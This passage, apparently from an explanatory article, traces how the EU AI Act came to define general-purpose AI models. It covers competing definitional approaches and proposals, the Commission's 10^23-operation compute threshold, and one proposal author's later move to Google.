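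The quantity approach counts the tasks a system can perform. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit, had suggested an official EU list of tasks and a threshold of, for example, ten that a system could foreseeably perform without substantial modification. No such list existed, so Uuk and colleagues looked at collections that could serve as a template. O*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and a shorter list of some 300 work activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, had 213 tasks.

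The number of tasks counted depends heavily on the list used. O*NET's task statements separate "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them, so one modest ability could count twice. A threshold of ten would be easy to reach on a list of 19,500 tasks and much harder on a list of 300. Officials would also have to keep adding new tasks as products changed, and a developer could deliberately stay just below the threshold.

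Counting also doesn't measure quality. A basic autocomplete program could in principle write a complex report, but badly. The performance approach therefore measures how well a system does each task, usually with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Benchmarks already exist for many kinds of AI, so this approach is fairly flexible. But officials would have to agree on which ones to use and what score is good enough, and some benchmarks measure something other than what their designers intended. Developers might also misrepresent what their systems can do to avoid scrutiny.

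Adaptability means how easily a system takes on new tasks. Uuk and colleagues suggested looking for zero-shot and few-shot learning, in which a system performs a task after seeing no examples or only a few. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, showed why adaptability matters. Its makers had customised the model for role-playing, but the model still had no fixed purpose, because players could use prompts to reach its other abilities.

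This approach comes closest to the 2022 definition because it tests for tasks beyond a system's original training. It would still miss some systems, since not every system without a fixed purpose can learn from so few examples. Systems may also improve enough to do new tasks with hardly any adaptation, in which case a test of how well they adapt would need to change.

Emergence refers to abilities that appear as developers increase a model's size, data or computing power. A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, may do things that a similar model with one billion cannot. Uuk and colleagues cited a count of more than 100 such abilities in language models. An emergent ability is good evidence that a system has no fixed set of tasks, but its absence proves little, because users may not have found the right input yet. Regulators can't always predict emergence before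 a developer has trained the system. Most of the evidence came from language models, which made the approach inflexible. Researchers also disagreed about whether the abilities were truly emergent.

The paper recommended that a system count as a GPAIS if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, but also said that they work best together. These two pieces of advice are hard to combine. A voice assistant with ten separate models could pass the quantity test and count as a GPAIS, even though the 2022 definition excludes it. Weighing all four approaches together would avoid this, but officials would have to use more judgement and companies would be less certain whether their systems qualified.

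Uuk (2023) wrote in a summary with the same title that he did not expect the Council or Parliament to settle the matter in their negotiations. He thought the Commission and European standards bodies should use the four approaches when they worked out the detailed criteria. The paper proposed no thresholds, so most of the difficult choices would have been left to the Commission and the standards bodies.

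### Rival definitions

Several other groups proposed wording during negotiations on the Act. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), by Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan, defined general purpose AI as systems that providers supply without a specific intended purpose and that can serve many purposes, including unforeseen ones. Defining the category by purpose fits the structure of the Act better than counting tasks does. It also gives more power to providers, who might escape the category by declaring a narrow purpose for a broad system, whereas the task-based definition depends on what the system can do.

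Siméon Campos and a co-author, Laurent, edited the institute's definition in 2023. They removed "be adapted to" and "intentionally", and required the tasks to be "valuable". According to *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (Triguero, Molina and colleagues, 2023), Campos and Laurent thought that including adaptation made the definition too broad. They gave the example of BERT, an older Google language model. Once fine-tuned for translation, BERT can't easily do anything else and poses little risk.

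Whether they were right depends on which risk the law is meant to address. If it is the danger from the most capable systems, the deletion removes many harmless ones. In its May brief, the institute was also concerned that a single flaw in a widely adapted model could spread into hundreds of products. For that risk, the original model's adaptability is the reason to regulate it, even if each adapted version is narrow.

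Triguero and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at the University of Granada, wanted a definition for research rather than legislation. They define a GPAIS as an advanced system "capable of effectively performing a range of distinct tasks" and grade it by features such as how well it handles new tasks, learns from limited data and recognises its own limitations. A "closed-world" system handles several tasks that its developers fixed in advance, while an "open-world" system must also handle new ones.

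They kept the task-based wording and found the institute's definition suitable for general use, but objected that it failed to separate a GPAIS from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a human can. They disagreed partly because their aims differed. Gutierrez and his co-authors had deliberately included any future AGI so that the law would not need a new category when the technology advanced. Researchers who want to compare today's systems have more use for the distinction.

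The larger disagreement is over closed-world systems, which are trained for a fixed set of several tasks. Triguero and colleagues classify such a system as a simple GPAIS, but under the institute's definition it has a fixed purpose. The table applies four of the definitions to the three earlier examples. The results are interpretations, and the definitions' authors might dispute some of them.

| Definition | Image classifier | GPT-3 | Voice assistant with separate models |
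|---|---|---|---|
| Council draft | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Gutierrez and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla | Only if supplied without a specific purpose | Yes | Probably not |
| Triguero and colleagues | No | Yes | Probably, as a closed-world system |

All four definitions include GPT-3, so the choice mattered mainly for simpler systems, which some critics of the AI industry wanted to keep in. In a brief published by the AI Now Institute with more than 50 signatories, Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru, Gahntz and others argued that the category should cover a spectrum of technologies, not just chatbots and large language models. They wrote that the Council's definition "provides a good model". Gahntz had earlier helped write a narrower alternative for Mozilla.

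Their argument is strongest against a definition that describes only the leading products of its day. It applies less to the institute's definition, which covered systems of any type and size that could go beyond their training. That definition excluded widely used image and speech recognisers, which can also carry one error into many products. Gutierrez and his co-authors accepted this exclusion because the Act could still regulate such systems by their intended purpose. But the maker of a shared component would then have few duties if only its customers had put it to a high-risk use.

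## What the EU adopted, and his move to Google (2023 to 2026)

When Gutierrez and his co-authors published their proposal in October 2022, the European Parliament had not yet settled its position on the AI Act. Its committees agreed on a text in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote.

Parliament kept the Council's term, general purpose AI system, but redefined it, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2023) reported. The new definition covered any AI system that "can be used in and adapted to a wide range of applications", provided that its makers had not "intentionally and specifically designed" it for them. In the journal version of their proposal, Gutierrez and his co-authors noted that Parliament's definition resembled their own, which required a system's tasks to include some for which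 it "was not intentionally and specifically trained".

The main difference is that Parliament wrote "applications" where the proposal had "distinct tasks". The proposal excluded an image classifier that does the same task for many industries. Parliament's wording could have covered such a classifier if each industry counted as a separate application and the developer had not built it with those industries in mind.

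The definition also mattered less than its place in the text suggests, because Parliament created a second category, foundation models, and attached specific new obligations to it. It defined them as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many "distinctive tasks", a phrase that National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* also quotes.

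### The definition in the final Act

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which under Article 3(63) must show significant generality and be able to do "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Other developers must also be able to integrate them into a variety of systems or applications. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the full definition.

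| Element | Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing defined | AI system | AI system | AI model |
| Breadth | "a range of distinct tasks" | "a wide range of applications" | "a wide range of distinct tasks" |
| Quality | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "competently" |
| Adaptation | Counts towards the range of tasks | Part of the test | Not mentioned |
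| Unplanned uses | Some tasks outside its training | Applications outside its design | Not mentioned |
| Training method | Any | Any | Any, with large-scale self-supervision named as one case |
| Exception | None stated | None stated | Models used for research, development or prototyping before release |

Self-supervision means that a model learns from the data itself, for example by predicting the next word, without people labelling each example.

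The final Act keeps "distinct tasks" but drops the idea, which Gutierrez and his co-authors considered essential, that a general system can do tasks it wasn't trained for. Suppose a model can do only the fifty different jobs its developer trained it for. Under their proposal it is a fixed-purpose system, but under the Act it could be a general-purpose AI model if it does those jobs competently. On this point the law is closer to Triguero and colleagues, who counted closed-world systems as general purpose.

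The change from system to model removes some of the proposal's difficulties. A voice assistant made of separate single-task models contains no general-purpose model, so it stays outside the category, as Gutierrez and his co-authors wanted. MuZero, which they had counted as general purpose, probably falls outside it too, because each trained network plays only one game. The adopted definition also omits the word "adapted", so nobody has to decide whether retraining a network from scratch counts as adaptation.

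The Act still uses the term "general-purpose AI system", but now for a system that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, the legislators wanted to distinguish models from systems for legal certainty. The law can therefore place duties on the company that trained a model, even when another company sells the product.

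It has also created the new problem of separating a model from the system around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions of "AI model" were sparse and that some texts defined only a subtype, such as the general-purpose model, without defining "model" itself. As a result, it can be unclear whether a company that changes a product has modified the model or only the rest of the system. They proposed defining a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface.

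The problem of intended purpose, which had prompted the debate, remains for systems. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission proposed to look at how a provider describes its product. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system would count as high risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Regulators could then work from the provider's description, but providers would also have a reason to exclude high-risk uses on paper, whatever customers do in practice.

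### A threshold of computing power

The Act does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working test. A model is presumed to be general purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating point operations to train it and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A floating point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication.

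The Commission chose computing power because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines a model's size with the amount of training data. For language models, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, which gives roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or three times the threshold. A model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach it. BERT, the older model that Campos and Laurent wanted to exclude, is far below the line.

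Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the consultation draft set the threshold ten times lower. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research. The threshold therefore reflects a judgement about whom the law should cover rather than a point at which models become general.

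The Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy, and the legal definition overrides the numerical test in exceptional cases. Under the guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is not general purpose, although it passes that test. Models that only sharpen images or compose music are also excluded. A model that fails the test can still qualify if it does a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

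None of the four approaches that Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin compared in 2023 matches this test. Emergence is the closest, because it links new abilities to increases in model size, data and computing power, but the Commission does not check whether new abilities have appeared. The Commission rejected an exact list of tasks as unfeasible, which rules out the simplest form of the quantity approach. The exceptions still depend on both quantity and performance, since someone must judge how many tasks a model does and how well it does them. Adaptability, the fourth approach, has no direct role.

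The Commission has left the performance approach open and may later take benchmarks into account. In a study of the Act's terminology before the final agreement, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues had favoured defining foundation models by standardised evaluations of general-purpose capabilities. For now, the threshold gives Uuk and colleagues the test they wanted, one that takes few resources and leaves little uncertainty. It is less suited to covering different kinds of AI, which they also wanted. A model that could control robots in hundreds of physical tasks, but generated no language or pictures, would fail the numerical test and have to qualify as an exception.

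The EU does consider adaptation when deciding who is responsible for a modified model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The 2022 definition lacked this kind of limit on retraining, although the EU's limit serves a different purpose.

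Above a second threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning it could have a significant effect across the EU market. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

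The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's summary lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model and still gives the threshold as 10²³, though it misdates the guidelines to 2026. There was no sign of a later change by early December.

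The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

### Did the proposal influence the law?

The evidence that the proposal influenced the EU is strongest for Parliament's 2023 text. "Intentionally and specifically" is an unusual pair of adverbs, and the proposal had been public for about seven months when the committees voted. The Future of Life Institute was also lobbying Parliament on general purpose AI at the time. Parliament's drafters probably knew the proposal, though they could have taken the phrase from another text.

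The case is much weaker for the final Act, which dropped that phrase. It kept "distinct tasks", but those words could have come from elsewhere. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, use "distinctive tasks", the wording of Parliament's definition of foundation models. That definition resembles one from Stanford researchers, who introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, and adaptable to many downstream tasks. Most of the final definition could have come from those two sources. The Stanford version did not call the tasks distinct or distinctive, so the adjective may come from Gutierrez's proposal, but a single adjective is weak evidence of his influence.

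A negotiating draft from December 2023, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, has almost the final wording and gives no source for it. The draft marks its changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal", so Commission officials probably wrote much of the text. One of its recitals said models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, "can display significant generality". The final version of the recital says they should be considered to display it, which gave the Commission a stronger basis for a numerical test.

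Others had pressed for similar changes. At the roundtable described in *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, Alexandra Belias of DeepMind recommended criteria such as the range of tasks a model can perform, and Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture suggested the term "foundation models". Triguero and colleagues' phrase, "capable of effectively performing a range of distinct tasks", is closer to the final Act than the institute's wording is. They had read the institute's definition, so their version is not independent of it, but it shows how easily such wording spreads from one text to another.

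Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* traces the change to the success of ChatGPT in late 2022, which left legislators trying to fit such tools into a law organised by intended purpose. They would have needed a new category even if Gutierrez had not proposed one. He may have influenced its wording. Similar phrases alone cannot establish that, but a drafting note or a negotiator's account could.

### From the institute to Google

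Gutierrez has since left the Future of Life Institute. Its biography of him says that he "was" a policy researcher there, and by May 2026 his name was not on its staff page, *Our people*. His OECD profile still lists his old post.

The 2026 speaker page for SXSW London, a technology and arts festival, lists him as Google's Principal Product Policy Lead for Agentic AI and Google Labs. The page's heading misspells his surname as "Guiterrez", but its description of his soft law database and his review of US law clearly identifies him. AI agents act on a user's behalf, for example by working across several apps to complete a job. Google Labs lets the public try the company's early AI prototypes and products.

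Gutierrez moved to Google sometime between June 2023, when he published the comparison of four approaches with Uuk and Tamkin, and the festival in mid-2026, but the exact date is not public. Google, whose AI principles he had earlier catalogued as internal norms, now has to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Little is public about what he does there, and the company's positions on agents or the AI Act are not evidence of his own views.
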